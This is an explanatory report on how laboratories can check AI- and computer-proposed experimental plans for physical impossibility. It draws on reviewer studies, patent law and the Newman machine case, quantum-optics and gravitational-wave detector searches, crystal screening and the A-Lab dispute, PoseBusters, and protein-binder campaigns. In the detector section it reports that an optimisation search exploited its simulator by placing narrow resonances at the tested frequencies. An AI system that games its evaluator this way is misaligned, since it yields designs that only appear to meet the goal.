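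The human average is also an imprecise standard. The four reviewers often disagreed, and their accuracy in identifying the type of author ranged from 59 to 88 per cent. Sometimes one reviewer took a feature as a sign of a human author while another took it as a sign of AI. The averages also hide differences between projects. The reviewers preferred the human-written plan in five of the eight.

None of these scores measures how well people or models detect a physically impossible plan. The feasibility score covered realistic timelines and preparation for risks, and nobody had deliberately put a violation of a physical law in the plans. Such a violation might lower the score for methods, where 1 meant "incorrect, unworkable, or irrelevant". But a plan that scored 1 for methods and 5 for everything else would average 4, higher than the average score that human reviewers gave any of the four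 kinds of author. A laboratory screening for impossibility should therefore ask reviewers which requirement the plan cannot meet, and why.

### Knowing when the page is not enough

A reviewer also has to recognise when a plan contains too little information to judge. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured a related skill, knowing when an experiment's result can be predicted. Its 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology are based on papers published after March 2025. One question is how far the output of a certain light modulator drifts in 16 minutes, and the accepted answers range from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels.

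Fifteen models and a group of experts in the matching fields predicted the results of the experiments. They also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 20 per cent of the time, and each model between 14 and 26 per cent. However, the experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the results they rated least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever rating they gave, even when they reported high confidence.

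Models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as predictable, so the ratings depended partly on the questions themselves and not only on what each expert knew.

The 80 per cent figure probably rests on a small share of the answers. The experts' overall accuracy was 20 per cent, so if they were right at least 5 per cent of the time at every other rating, at most a fifth of their answers had the highest rating. The experts therefore knew when they could make a good prediction, but such cases were uncommon.

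Most of the models were released in 2025, and the newest, including GPT-5.2, came out that December. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *SciPredict* page listed nothing newer in April 2026, and nobody seems to have published later results. Today's models may be better at judging their own predictions.

Predicting a result is harder than checking a stated limit, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how often experts or models would miss an impossible plan. The pattern in the ratings is more relevant. An expert's answer of "I can't tell from this" is informative, so the laboratory should record it instead of forcing a yes or no. The tested models' reported confidence was of little use for deciding which of their predictions to trust. *PHYSDOX* also measured agreement between repeated votes, which was a better guide to a model's reliability.

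Experts can also help a model by writing down what it should consider. Sehwag and colleagues had experts list background facts for each experiment, and these lists raised the models' accuracy by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points, even though most of the facts were already part of the models' existing knowledge. Lists the models generated themselves usually lowered their accuracy. An expert's note on a laboratory's conditions might similarly improve a model's feasibility check, but the study did not test this.

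### How the US Patent Office handles impossible machines

Patent examiners have long reviewed proposals for machines that cannot work. US law grants patents only for useful inventions, and Seymore (2011) explains in *Patently Impossible* that an invention that cannot produce its intended result is not useful in this sense. Examiners judge this from the viewpoint of a person with ordinary skill in the field. Proposals such as perpetual motion machines and cold fusion raise suspicion immediately.

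Guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office describes such rejections as rare and warns examiners not to call a claimed use "incredible" unless a rejection is clearly justified. BlueIron IP's *How does the USPTO handle “incredible” or “wholly inoperative” inventions?*, a guide for applicants, quotes the standard that an invention must be "totally incapable of achieving a useful result" to be rejected, so one that works only partly can pass.

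According to the USPTO's *608.03 Models, Exhibits, Specimens* (2012), patent examiners do not ordinarily ask for a model as proof that a device works, except in cases involving perpetual motion. If an examiner doubts that another kind of device works, the applicant has to show that it does but may choose how. The regulations also let the office demand a model whenever it considers one necessary to examine an application.

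The examiner therefore bears the burden of proof first, and needs a reasonable basis for doubt before it passes to the applicant. *Ex parte Carpenter*, a later decision by the office's appeal board, took this rule from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, which had applied it to the inventor Joseph Newman.

### Newman's machine

Newman applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input", and the appeal board rejected the application in 1982. In *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the board's reasoning that such a machine could feed part of its output back into its input and run forever without a source of energy. For example, a machine that produced 125 joules from every 100 could use 100 of them to keep itself running and supply the other 25.

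Newman, however, had measurements to support his claim. *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the Federal Circuit's appeal decision, describes reports from universities and elsewhere in which the device appeared to produce more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. A special master appointed by the district court to examine the evidence called the evidence for this "overwhelming" and pointed out that nobody had presented contrary measurements. The Patent Office had argued from the laws of thermodynamics but had not tested the machine.

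The district court sent the application back for re-examination and later ordered Newman to hand over a device for testing. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, tested it between March and June 1986. *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) explains why its power was hard to measure. The device connected a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries to a coil and interrupted the connection 24 times per turn of a magnet, so the voltage and current came in sharp spikes, with peaks up to about ten times the root-mean-square value, the kind of average that determines the power in a resistor. Many instruments give wrong readings for such a signal.

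A simple voltmeter may measure the peak voltage and divide it by 1.41, which is correct for a smooth sine wave. For a signal whose peak is ten times its root-mean-square value, the correct divisor is 10, so the meter would overstate the voltage about sevenfold. Power in a resistor grows with the square of the voltage, so the calculated output would be 50 times too high. Such an error could make an ordinary motor look like a source of free energy, and it might explain the earlier reports.

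Hebner and colleagues measured both the input and the output in at least two independent or nearly independent ways. Some of their choices favoured Newman's claim. They kept replacing worn insulating tape because the device was most efficient with fresh tape. They also put a filter in the input circuit that made the measured input lower than the true input, raising the apparent efficiency. Even so, the input exceeded the output in every test.

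The Federal Circuit reported that the efficiency ranged from 27 to 77 per cent. It upheld the rejection in July 1989, almost eight years after an examiner first rejected the application. Newman argued that the test was unfair, although nobody on his side had responded to the proposed test plan or observed the tests.

The board doubted only that the motor's efficiency could exceed 100 per cent, not that a skilled person could build it. A reviewer of a research plan needs to identify just as precisely the result the plan is meant to achieve, because a small change to that result can make an impossible plan workable.

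A laboratory could place the burden of proof in a similar way. To stop a plan, a reviewer would first have to name the requirement it cannot meet and give the calculation or reason. The person responsible for the plan would then have to find an error in that reasoning, change the plan or demonstrate the doubtful step. For most faults, that person could choose the evidence, but a plan that contradicts conservation of energy should need an independent measurement with instruments that suit the signal.

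An AI-written plan may have no author who can answer reviewers' questions, so a laboratory that adopts this rule should name a person responsible for the plan before the review begins. Otherwise the reviewers have to defend the plan as well as challenge it, while another plan can be generated with very little effort.

The patent system gives no error rates to compare with those of other checks. It certainly misses some impossible inventions, since Seymore mentions the attention that absurd patents have received. False alarms are harder to count, because someone would have to build the rejected machines to see whether they work.

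### Dividing the work

The table separates recommendations that have some evidence behind them from those that are only advice.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Do not rank AI-written and human-written plans together by a model's score | Evidence from the 32 plans of Liu and colleagues |
| Use more than one reviewer | Evidence from the same study that reviewers often disagree |
| Let reviewers answer "cannot tell" | Indirect evidence from Sehwag and colleagues, who studied predictions of results |
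| Include somebody who uses the actual instrument | Advice |
| Ask for the violated requirement instead of a score | Advice, because an average can hide an unworkable method |
| Show the plan before the machine's verdict | Advice |
| Limit the number of plans per session | Advice |

Reviewers should receive the whole plan, its goal, and the name and location of the actual instrument. They also need the list of quantities, with the gaps marked, so that they can spend their time on what the list lacks. The software's calculations and the model's verdict should stay in a separate file. Reviewers can open it after writing down their own concerns, then look into any disagreement. If the laboratory keeps both sets of notes, it can later count the faults each check found.

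This order matters because a reviewer who has already seen "no violation found" may look less carefully. As an invented example, suppose the machine misses 20 per cent of impossible plans and a reviewer working alone misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 2 per cent of the impossible plans get past both. But if seeing the machine's approval makes the reviewer overlook half of the plans that the machine missed, 10 per cent get past both, which is no better than the reviewer working alone. Real misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. In *PHYSDOX*, models missed more faults after seeing a rule checker's output, but that is only indirect evidence about people.

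Little evidence exists on how many plans a person can review well. Liu and colleagues kept their plans to about a page mainly to limit the workload, and each reviewer scored all 32. They do not report how long this took or whether reviewers scored the later plans less carefully. A detailed protocol takes much longer. Sehwag and colleagues needed 7,380 hours of expert work to prepare 405 questions, or about 18 hours each, although this included choosing the papers, writing the questions and several rounds of checking.

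A laboratory can estimate its own reviewing capacity. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, a reviewer can finish five plans in a four-hour session, and 100 plans a week would take 20 sessions. The laboratory would do well to time its first ten reviews before promising a number. It can also insert plans with known faults at different points in a session, and shorten the sessions if reviewers miss more of the faults towards the end.

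## How machine-proposed designs have been checked

Search programs and language models have proposed more optical experiments, detectors, crystals and proteins than any panel could review. In each case it matters which physical limits the search enforced, which ones people checked later, and whether anyone built the result.

### Optics experiments designed by computer

Physicists have used computers to design quantum-optics experiments for about a decade. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) introduced Melvin, a program that assembles crystals, mirrors and other parts at random, calculates the quantum state each arrangement would produce, and keeps the arrangements that meet a stated goal. Because Melvin calculates each result from the rules of quantum mechanics for ideal parts, every proposal obeys those rules.

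One early proposal from the program Melvin looked impossible. Scientific American recounts that the physicist Mario Krenn gave Melvin two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions (three modes). Krenn expected combinations of at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but one solution had far more, and he at first took it for a software error. The program had used a technique that research groups had developed in 1991 and 1994. The limit of nine assumed that the two pairs could be combined in only one way, so a reviewer who treated it as a physical law would have rejected a workable design.

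Later programs made their proposals easier for people to examine. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) presented Theseus, which draws an experiment as a graph that a physicist can interpret. Its successor, PyTheus, found 100 new or improved designs (*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus*, 2022). Reading such a graph helps a physicist see why the unwanted photon patterns cancel, and so judge whether the design relies on an assumption that does not hold for a real crystal.

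A correct graph can still describe an experiment that would take decades. Suppose a laser fires 80 million pulses a second, each source produces a photon pair in 1 per cent of pulses, and 20 per cent of photons reach a detector and trigger it. An experiment with six photons needs three sources to fire together, so the rate of complete events is

80,000,000 × 0.01³ × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.005 per second,

or about 18 an hour. With ten photons and five sources, the laboratory would wait 39 years for one event. Raising the pair probability to 10 per cent shortens the wait to about 3.4 hours, but each source that fires then produces an extra pair roughly one time in ten, which contaminates the state. Anyone who takes a design from such a list should do this calculation with the efficiencies of the actual laboratory.

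An abstract graph also leaves out beam shape. *esQueranto* (2026) describes a newer program whose search can account for the beams' spatial form and their spread as they travel.

Experimenters have built some of these designs. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) reviews search methods whose proposals later worked in laboratories, and *esQueranto* also mentions several that experimenters have built. Slides by Krenn list computer-inspired ideas, including a 2023 experiment by Qian and colleagues in which an undetected photon controls the interference of several others. Quanta Magazine reports that a team in China built and tested another design. Experimenters choose proposals that suit their equipment and look likely to work, so these examples are a favourable sample and don't give a success rate.

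Language models have begun to do similar work. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) describes one that writes blueprints for whole families of quantum states instead of single setups. A simulator can confirm the small members of a family, but the calculation soon becomes too large, so a checker needs a mathematical argument that the pattern continues for the bigger members. *Anubuddhi* (2025) presents a group of language-model agents that both design and simulate an experiment. If the agents choose which effects the simulation includes, an effect they overlooked in the design will probably be missing from the simulation too.

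### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

A gravitational wave slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect this by sending laser light down two 4 km arms and comparing the returning beams. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program to search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors.

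They started from a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable values, and extreme settings make parts disappear. A mirror that transmits all light might as well not be there, so by changing numbers the program can also change the layout. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The search enforced these limits, which follow the design of LIGO Voyager, a proposed successor to today's detectors:

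| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Optical path | 10 cm to 4 km |
| Suspended mass | 10 g to 200 kg |
| Light lost at each element | at least 5 parts per million |
| Light transmitted by each element | at least 15 parts per million |
| Noise reduction from squeezed light | up to 10 decibels |
| Power passing through an element | up to 2 kW |
| Power reflected by an element | up to 3.5 MW |

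The simulator included quantum noise, meaning photon shot noise and the uneven push that photons give the mirrors. It also included fluctuations in the lasers' frequency and intensity, at the levels measured during LIGO's third observing run. The main search left out seismic noise and thermal noise, which is the trembling of the mirrors and their coatings caused by heat. Some designs in the published collection take these noise sources into account.

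The program never tried sizes or masses outside their allowed ranges, such as a mirror lighter than 10 g, but it could try a design with too much power and subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty rises steeply near the power limit and levels off well above it, so a large enough gain in sensitivity could in principle outweigh the penalty. A checker should therefore read the power at every element of the finished design. The paper also gives two values for the limit on transmitted power, 2 kW in its list of ranges and 5 kW in its description of the penalty, so a design with 3 kW of transmitted power would meet only the second.

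Krenn and colleagues report that the search found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager. The text gives the total as 50, but the numbers for the four frequency ranges add up to 59. The comparison was demanding because the researchers first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings to each range. The best designs were still 2.2 to 5.3 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager at their best frequencies.

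One design for studying the aftermath of a collision between two neutron stars improves average sensitivity by a factor of 4.1 and could raise the number of observable events by a factor of 68.7. The second number is roughly the cube of the first, because a detector that sees 4.1 times as far covers 4.1³ times the volume. Anything the simulation leaves out that affects sensitivity therefore has a much larger effect on the event rate. The 68.7 figure also applies only to the original, complicated design. The simplified version that the paper explains and draws in detail is half as sensitive, which would cut the gain in events to a factor of about 9.

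#### What the search missed

The program judged each design at 100 separate frequencies. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, it produced designs with very narrow resonances exactly at the tested frequencies, another case of a search exploiting its simulator. Whether 100 is enough depends on how narrow a resonance the permitted mirrors allow. Between two mirrors 4 km apart, resonances repeat every c/2L = 37,500 Hz. If each mirror transmits 15 parts per million and loses another 5, the light loses 40 parts per million on a round trip, and the width of a resonance is

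37,500 Hz × 0.00004/(2π) ≈ 0.24 Hz.

One hundred evenly spaced frequencies from 800 to 3,000 Hz lie 22 Hz apart, so the limits would allow a resonance about 90 times narrower than the spacing. Recalculating a finished design on a much finer set of frequencies would expose such a peak and takes little time compared with the search.

Thermal noise was a more serious omission. After simplifying their best designs, Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise and found it "unacceptably high" in those with short cavities between lightweight mirrors. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised these designs again. A longer cavity allows a wider spot of light on the mirror, which averages out more of the coating's thermal motion. If the cavity's shape stays the same, the spot's width grows with the square root of the cavity's length, so a cavity 50 times as long has a spot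 about 7 times as wide and about a seventh of this noise.

Even a tolerable amount of thermal noise reduces the benefit of the new layouts. The total of independent noises is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a detector has a quantum noise of 1 and a thermal noise of 0.5, in the same units, and a new design cuts the quantum noise to 0.25, the total falls from √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 to √(0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.56. Sensitivity doubles, whereas a calculation that included only quantum noise would give a fourfold improvement.

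The table of limits also permits combinations that could not work. For example, it allows a 10 g silicon mirror to reflect 3.5 MW. Such a mirror has a surface of about 15 square centimetres and can radiate at most about 0.02 watts at 123 K, the planned temperature of Voyager's mirrors. If it absorbed only one millionth of the 3.5 MW, it would take in 3.5 watts, more than 150 times what it can radiate. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that cooling lightweight mirrors at high power is a challenge. They also warn that driving the detector with two separate lasers requires exceptionally precise synchronisation, and suggest splitting the beam of a single laser instead.

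Nobody has reported building any of these detectors. Quanta Magazine quotes Adhikari's more modest estimate that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the program found. Because the number of detectable events grows with the cube of sensitivity, that would mean 33 to 52 per cent more events.

*Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, a review published in Nature on 2 September 2026, describes the whole field as a search for the best designs in a vast space of possible hardware. HotHardware's article on the review, *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, says AI can find setups that "surpass human designs in precision and capability". For the gravitational-wave detectors, this is true only of calculated performance.

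### Screening crystals by energy

Chemists who predict new crystals by computer can generate millions of arrangements of atoms, but most of these would be unstable. They usually screen each candidate by comparing its energy with that of the substances it could break down into.

In a simple example, the pure elements A and B are assigned an energy of zero, and their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A candidate A₃B could break down into AB and pure A. Half of its atoms would end up in AB, so the mixture would have an energy of −0.50 eV per atom. If the candidate's energy is −0.47 eV per atom, it is 0.03 eV, or 30 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom above the mixture and can lower its energy by breaking down. If its energy is −0.52 eV per atom, it is more stable than the mixture.

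On a graph of energy against composition, the mixtures with the lowest possible energy form a line called the convex hull. The candidate's energy above the hull is its distance from that line. A value of zero means no known combination has a lower energy.

The result depends on which competing compounds are known, so a later discovery can change it even if the candidate stays the same. Suppose somebody finds a compound A₂B with a formation energy of −0.75 eV per atom. A₃B could then break down into A₂B and A, with an average formation energy of −0.5625 eV per atom. The A₃B candidate, at −0.52 eV per atom, would now lie 42.5 meV per atom above the hull.

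In 2023 Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this screen in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which listed 2.2 million predicted structures, about 381,000 of them on the updated hull. "Stable" here means that a crystal's calculated energy is low at absolute zero, not that anybody knows how to make it. A crystal slightly above the hull can still exist. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms can't easily rearrange.

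A synthesis plan therefore needs more than a low energy. *Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model for end-to-end inorganic crystal synthesis planning* (2026) combines energy with records of the starting materials, temperatures, pressures and difficulties reported in published experiments. The researchers excluded purely theoretical papers and, after several rounds of automated review, inspected 500 materials and their records by hand. For thin films, they also recorded the surface on which the crystal grew, because the surface can determine what grows.

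### The A-Lab and its 41 compounds

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is the best-known attempt to make predicted crystals automatically (Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues, Nature, 2023). Its robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. Software trained on published recipes proposes the starting materials and temperature, and a second program suggests changes if the first attempts fail.

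The two main requirements were that each target lie on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, and that calculations indicate it would survive in air. In 17 days the laboratory worked on 58 targets and reported making 41 of them, or 71 per cent, as the main part of the product. The paper presented them as new compounds. Most failures came from reactions that were too slow, which the energy screen cannot predict.

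Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues examined the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They called the automated analysis of the X-ray data unreliable. They also estimated that about two-thirds of the products were probably known substances in which two elements randomly share the same positions, whereas the predictions had given each element its own positions.

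Heat favours this kind of disorder. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, their entropy lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. At 1,000 °C this comes to

0.110 eV × 0.693 ≈ 76 meV.

If a quarter of the atoms occupy such positions, the gain is 19 meV per atom. A calculation for absolute zero that shows the ordered crystal to be more stable by 10 meV per atom would then be wrong about which form is stable at the furnace temperature. The plan might therefore specify a crystal that cannot form at the temperature it gives.

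X-rays can reveal the difference, but not always. Ordering adds extra peaks to the pattern. In the simplest case, with two elements alternating between the corners and centres of cubes, the strength of an extra peak relative to a main one is roughly

(Z₁ − Z₂)²/(Z₁ + Z₂)²,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the numbers of electrons in the two atoms. For sodium and caesium, with 11 and 55, this gives 44 per cent. For manganese and iron, with 25 and 26, it gives 0.04 per cent, which would normally disappear in the background of a routine measurement. A laboratory that wants to claim an ordered compound of manganese and iron needs another method, such as neutron diffraction, and a checker can establish this before anyone mixes the powders.

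Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but defended the study as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The two sides were partly arguing about different questions, because a robot that makes a known disordered compound has carried out a synthesis even though it hasn't made the target or discovered anything.

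The paper's title may have changed since. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026) cites the original wording, the synthesis of "novel materials", while *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* (2026) cites "inorganic materials". The second version would fit a correction that dropped the claim of novelty, but a citation is not enough to establish that. The current version on the journal's site is worth checking before using the figure of 41.

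### Recipes for one particular furnace

A known compound can still fail to grow because the recipe was developed on someone else's equipment. Molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor that can form sheets three atoms thick, is a common example. In the usual method, a furnace evaporates powders and the vapours react on a surface further along a tube.

Small differences in temperature have large effects here. The pressure of a vapour changes with temperature according to

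ln(p₂/p₁) = (ΔH/R)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂),

where ΔH is the heat needed to evaporate one mole and R is the gas constant. For a powder with a ΔH of 300 kJ per mole, going from 700 to 720 °C roughly doubles the vapour pressure. So if the powder in one furnace sits 20 °C hotter than the display indicates, following the recipe exactly delivers twice as much material as its author intended. The shape of the container can matter too. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis* (2026), a review covering the growth of molybdenum disulfide, cites a study devoted to the effect of crucible geometry.

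In August 2026, Google researchers reported an experiment in which the language model Gemini adapted growth recipes to a particular furnace. Three two-dimensional semiconductors grew on the first attempt. The experiment directly tested an apparatus limit, namely whether this furnace could grow crystals of these materials.

The test is also small. If the laboratory tried only these three, the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37 per cent. Measuring how much the fitting contributed would require running the published recipes unchanged in the same furnace. The fitted recipes might not work in another furnace, but a plan for one laboratory only needs to work in that laboratory.

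### Molecules in impossible shapes

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket of a protein. Researchers usually count a computer's prediction of the fit as correct if the drug's atoms lie, on a root-mean-square average, within 2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. A prediction can pass this test even if it bends a ring that should be flat or puts two atoms in nearly the same place.

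Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane therefore wrote *PoseBusters* (2023), a set of checks that ask whether a predicted shape is physically and chemically reasonable. Its checks include the following:

| Check | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bond length | no more than 25 per cent outside the expected range | a carbon–carbon single bond, normally 1.54 Å, must measure between about 1.16 and 1.93 Å |
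| Flat rings | atoms within 0.25 Å of a common plane | a benzene ring must not buckle |
| Clash with the protein | atoms at least 75 per cent of the sum of their radii apart | two carbon atoms must be at least 2.55 Å apart |
| Strain energy | at most 100 times the average energy of 50 relaxed shapes of the molecule | if the average is 20 units, the limit is 2,000 |

The limits are loose enough to allow a carbon–carbon bond stretched by 20 per cent. Such a bond would hardly ever occur, because stretching it that far takes tens of times the thermal energy available at room temperature. A molecule that fails these checks is almost certainly wrong, but a badly strained one can still pass.

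The AI systems of the time often failed these checks. On 85 well-known protein–drug pairs, DiffDock, one of the leading systems, placed 72 per cent of the drugs within 2 Å of their measured positions, but only 47 per cent of its predictions were both accurate and physically valid. On 428 newer pairs the figures were 38 and 12 per cent, so about two-thirds of its accurate predictions failed at least one check. Requiring physical validity lowered the scores of two conventional programs, which calculate the forces between atoms, by only a few percentage points. Adjusting the AI predictions afterwards with a force calculation corrected many of the faults.

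Newer systems do better, partly because developers now test against these rules. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, placed far more drugs correctly on this benchmark than earlier systems, but 4.4 per cent of its predictions contained a molecule with the wrong handedness, meaning a mirror image of the correct form.

#### Changing the pocket

A model may predict a valid shape in the right place only because it memorized examples from its training data. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* by altering the pocket where a protein binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They had four systems, including AlphaFold 3, predict the complex again after each change.

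In one test, researchers replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in its binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly all the contacts with ATP. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky ring fills the pocket. A program that had learned the forces involved should have moved the ATP elsewhere or become much less confident. The programs tested largely kept placing it in the original pocket, even where it collided with the new side chains.

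*PoseBusters* can catch the collisions but not the glycine version of the protein. A molecule in the enlarged, empty pocket has normal bonds and touches nothing, so the prediction breaks no geometric rule, even though little remains to hold the molecule there. Laboratories can cheaply run a different check by comparing a program's predictions for the original protein and a deliberately ruined one. If the program predicts equally strong binding to both, its prediction for the original is poor evidence of binding.

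The study relies on chemical reasoning about how the altered proteins would behave, and some might bind ATP weakly or fail to fold. That uncertainty does little to justify a prediction in which atoms overlap.

### From 318,000 proteins to 17

Protein designs are easier to check than designs in the other fields here, because commercial laboratories can make and test hundreds of them within weeks. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how an internal model designed small proteins meant to attach to toxins from scorpion venom. The companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience tested 211 of these proteins.

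EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) gives most of the other figures, and InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок* (2026) adds the number of pairs the model screened by computer.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Designs generated in 64 hours | 318,484 |
| Pairs of protein and toxin screened by computer | 553,052 |
| Designs that Claude chose for testing | 180 |
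| Designs that researchers added, working with Claude | 31 |
| Designs tested in the laboratory | 211 |
| Designs that met the criteria for binding | 17 |

The success rate among the tested designs was 8 per cent, but it varied with the task. Of the 60 designs aimed at a single toxin, 11 succeeded, or 18 per cent. Of the other 151, six succeeded, or 4 per cent. None of the designs meant to bind several toxins qualified against more than one, and no design qualified against Ts1, one of the five toxins.

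#### What the computer screen measured

Anthropic's technical report on an earlier campaign describes how Claude ranked its designs before laboratory testing. Three structure-prediction models each predicted how the new protein would sit on its target, and the ranking depended mostly on their confidence in those predictions. Agreement between the predicted and intended positions counted for a quarter as much, so the screen was not mainly a check of physics. The report puts the score's ability to separate binders from other designs at 0.65, with or without the agreement between positions.

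Masters and colleagues found that models of this general type placed ATP in a binding pocket that had been destroyed. This fault may matter less for a newly invented protein, because less of what the models memorized in training applies to it. Their confidence is still an indirect measure of binding, so the real check was the laboratory test.

That test was fairly strict. According to InternetUA, a design had to bind stably in both companies' laboratories, reach a set strength, and show no noticeable binding to an unrelated human protein, which excludes proteins that bind indiscriminately. However, EconoTimes reports that only Adaptyv Bio tested one of the toxins, LqhIII. Two of the 17 successes bind that toxin, so they cannot have passed in both laboratories.

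Binding is also only the first requirement for an antivenom. Both laboratories used artificially produced toxins, and nobody has yet tested whether the proteins bind toxin from real venom, stop it from acting on cells or protect an animal. Anthropic has released all 211 designs with their results, so others can look for signs that would have predicted the failures.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a much higher success rate for the earlier campaign. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. Most of those targets were standard test cases that researchers had studied extensively. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to bind, probably because the protein's smooth, hydrophilic surface offers little for a design to bind to.

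A sixteenth target was excluded because the protein clumped together and stuck to other things, which made the measurements inconclusive and ruled out a fair test of any design. Testing the target alone before ordering designs could have revealed this fault in the measurement plan.

#### The rejected designs

Neither campaign shows how many good designs the computer screen rejected, because cost limited laboratory testing to the designs it selected. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026), by the investment research firm that helped with the scorpion campaign, reports that Claude used more than 300 graphics processors at once. The firm's laboratory bill was about $150,000, according to an EconoTimes headline, which would be about $700 per tested design. At that price, testing all 318,484 designs would cost over $220 million.

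The laboratory could afford to test a random sample of 30 rejected designs, which would cost about $21,000. If none bound, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 10 per cent of the rejected designs would have worked. If three bound, a rate of 10 per cent, the screen would be little better than chance, since 8 per cent of the selected designs succeeded.

### Where the checks were strongest

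| Case | Limits in the search | Later checks | Main weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum optics | quantum mechanics of ideal parts | interpretation by physicists, experiments | losses and waiting times | several built |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | quantum and laser noise, size, mass, power | calculation of thermal noise | heat in short cavities | none built |
| A-Lab crystals | energy at absolute zero, stability in air | automated X-ray analysis, then outside chemists | disorder and misidentified products | 41 reported, novelty disputed |
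| Scorpion-toxin binders | mainly confidence of prediction models | binding tests with a control protein | indirect measure of binding | 17 binders |

The gravitational-wave search had the best checks before any experiment. The equations for light and mirrors are well established, the field already uses the simulator, and it is clear whether a design exceeds a power limit. Krenn and colleagues list a reliable and reasonably fast simulator among the conditions for using their method elsewhere. But because nobody has built any of the proposed detectors, an effect that the simulator omits can go unnoticed until somebody thinks to calculate it, as happened with thermal noise.

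The scorpion campaign used weaker physics to screen its designs but had the strongest check afterwards. Companies that had not designed the proteins measured them, mostly in two laboratories, against a stated threshold and with a control. A wrong prediction showed up as a failure and cost a few hundred dollars.

At the A-Lab, the laboratory's own software identified what the robots had made. An error in that analysis could record a failed synthesis as a success and stop the system from trying another recipe. Chemists found the problem without new experiments, using only the published X-ray data and their knowledge of which disordered compounds already existed. They could have checked the first few products the same way while the robots were still running.

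## Deciding what to do with a flagged plan

A flagged plan seems to exceed a physical limit, but the limit may not apply. Most physical limits are theorems with assumptions, and an unusual method may break one of them. The program Melvin got past a supposed limit of nine dimensions in this way. A laboratory therefore needs a way to tell whether a limit applies, and a rule for how much to spend on finding out.

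### How microscopes got past the diffraction limit

A lens cannot focus light to a point, because light spreads as a wave. In 1873 Ernst Abbe derived the smallest distance at which a microscope can separate two details:

d = λ/(2NA),

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For 600 nm light and an aperture of 1.4, d is 214 nm. A checker who knows this formula would flag a plan to separate two proteins 30 nm apart with such a lens.

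Yet the plan could work with stimulated emission depletion (STED) microscopy, which Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed in 1994. Sahl and Hell (2019), in *High-Resolution 3D Light Microscopy with STED and RESOLFT*, describe how it works:

1. A pulse of light excites the dye molecules in a spot about 200 nm wide.
2. Before they can glow, a ring-shaped beam with a dark centre forces the molecules around the centre back to their unexcited state. Its wavelength is longer, so it switches molecules off without exciting them.
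3. The detector collects the glow of the molecules left in the middle.
4. Both beams move on, and the image builds up point by point.

Diffraction also limits how narrow the ring can be, but a brighter ring switches off molecules closer to its centre, where its light is weak.

Bechhoefer (2014), in *What is superresolution microscopy?*, derives the resolution in a few lines. Let x be the distance from the centre, in units of d. The first pulse excites molecules roughly in proportion to e^(−x²/2). Near the centre, the ring's intensity grows as x². Each molecule has a constant chance per unit of time of being switched off, as in radioactive decay, so the fraction that stays excited is e^(−(I/I_sat)x²/2). Here I is the ring's intensity and I_sat is the saturation intensity, which depends on the dye. Multiplying the two gives

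e^(−(1 + I/I_sat)x²/2),

a bell curve of the same shape but narrower, so that

d_STED = d/√(1 + I/I_sat).

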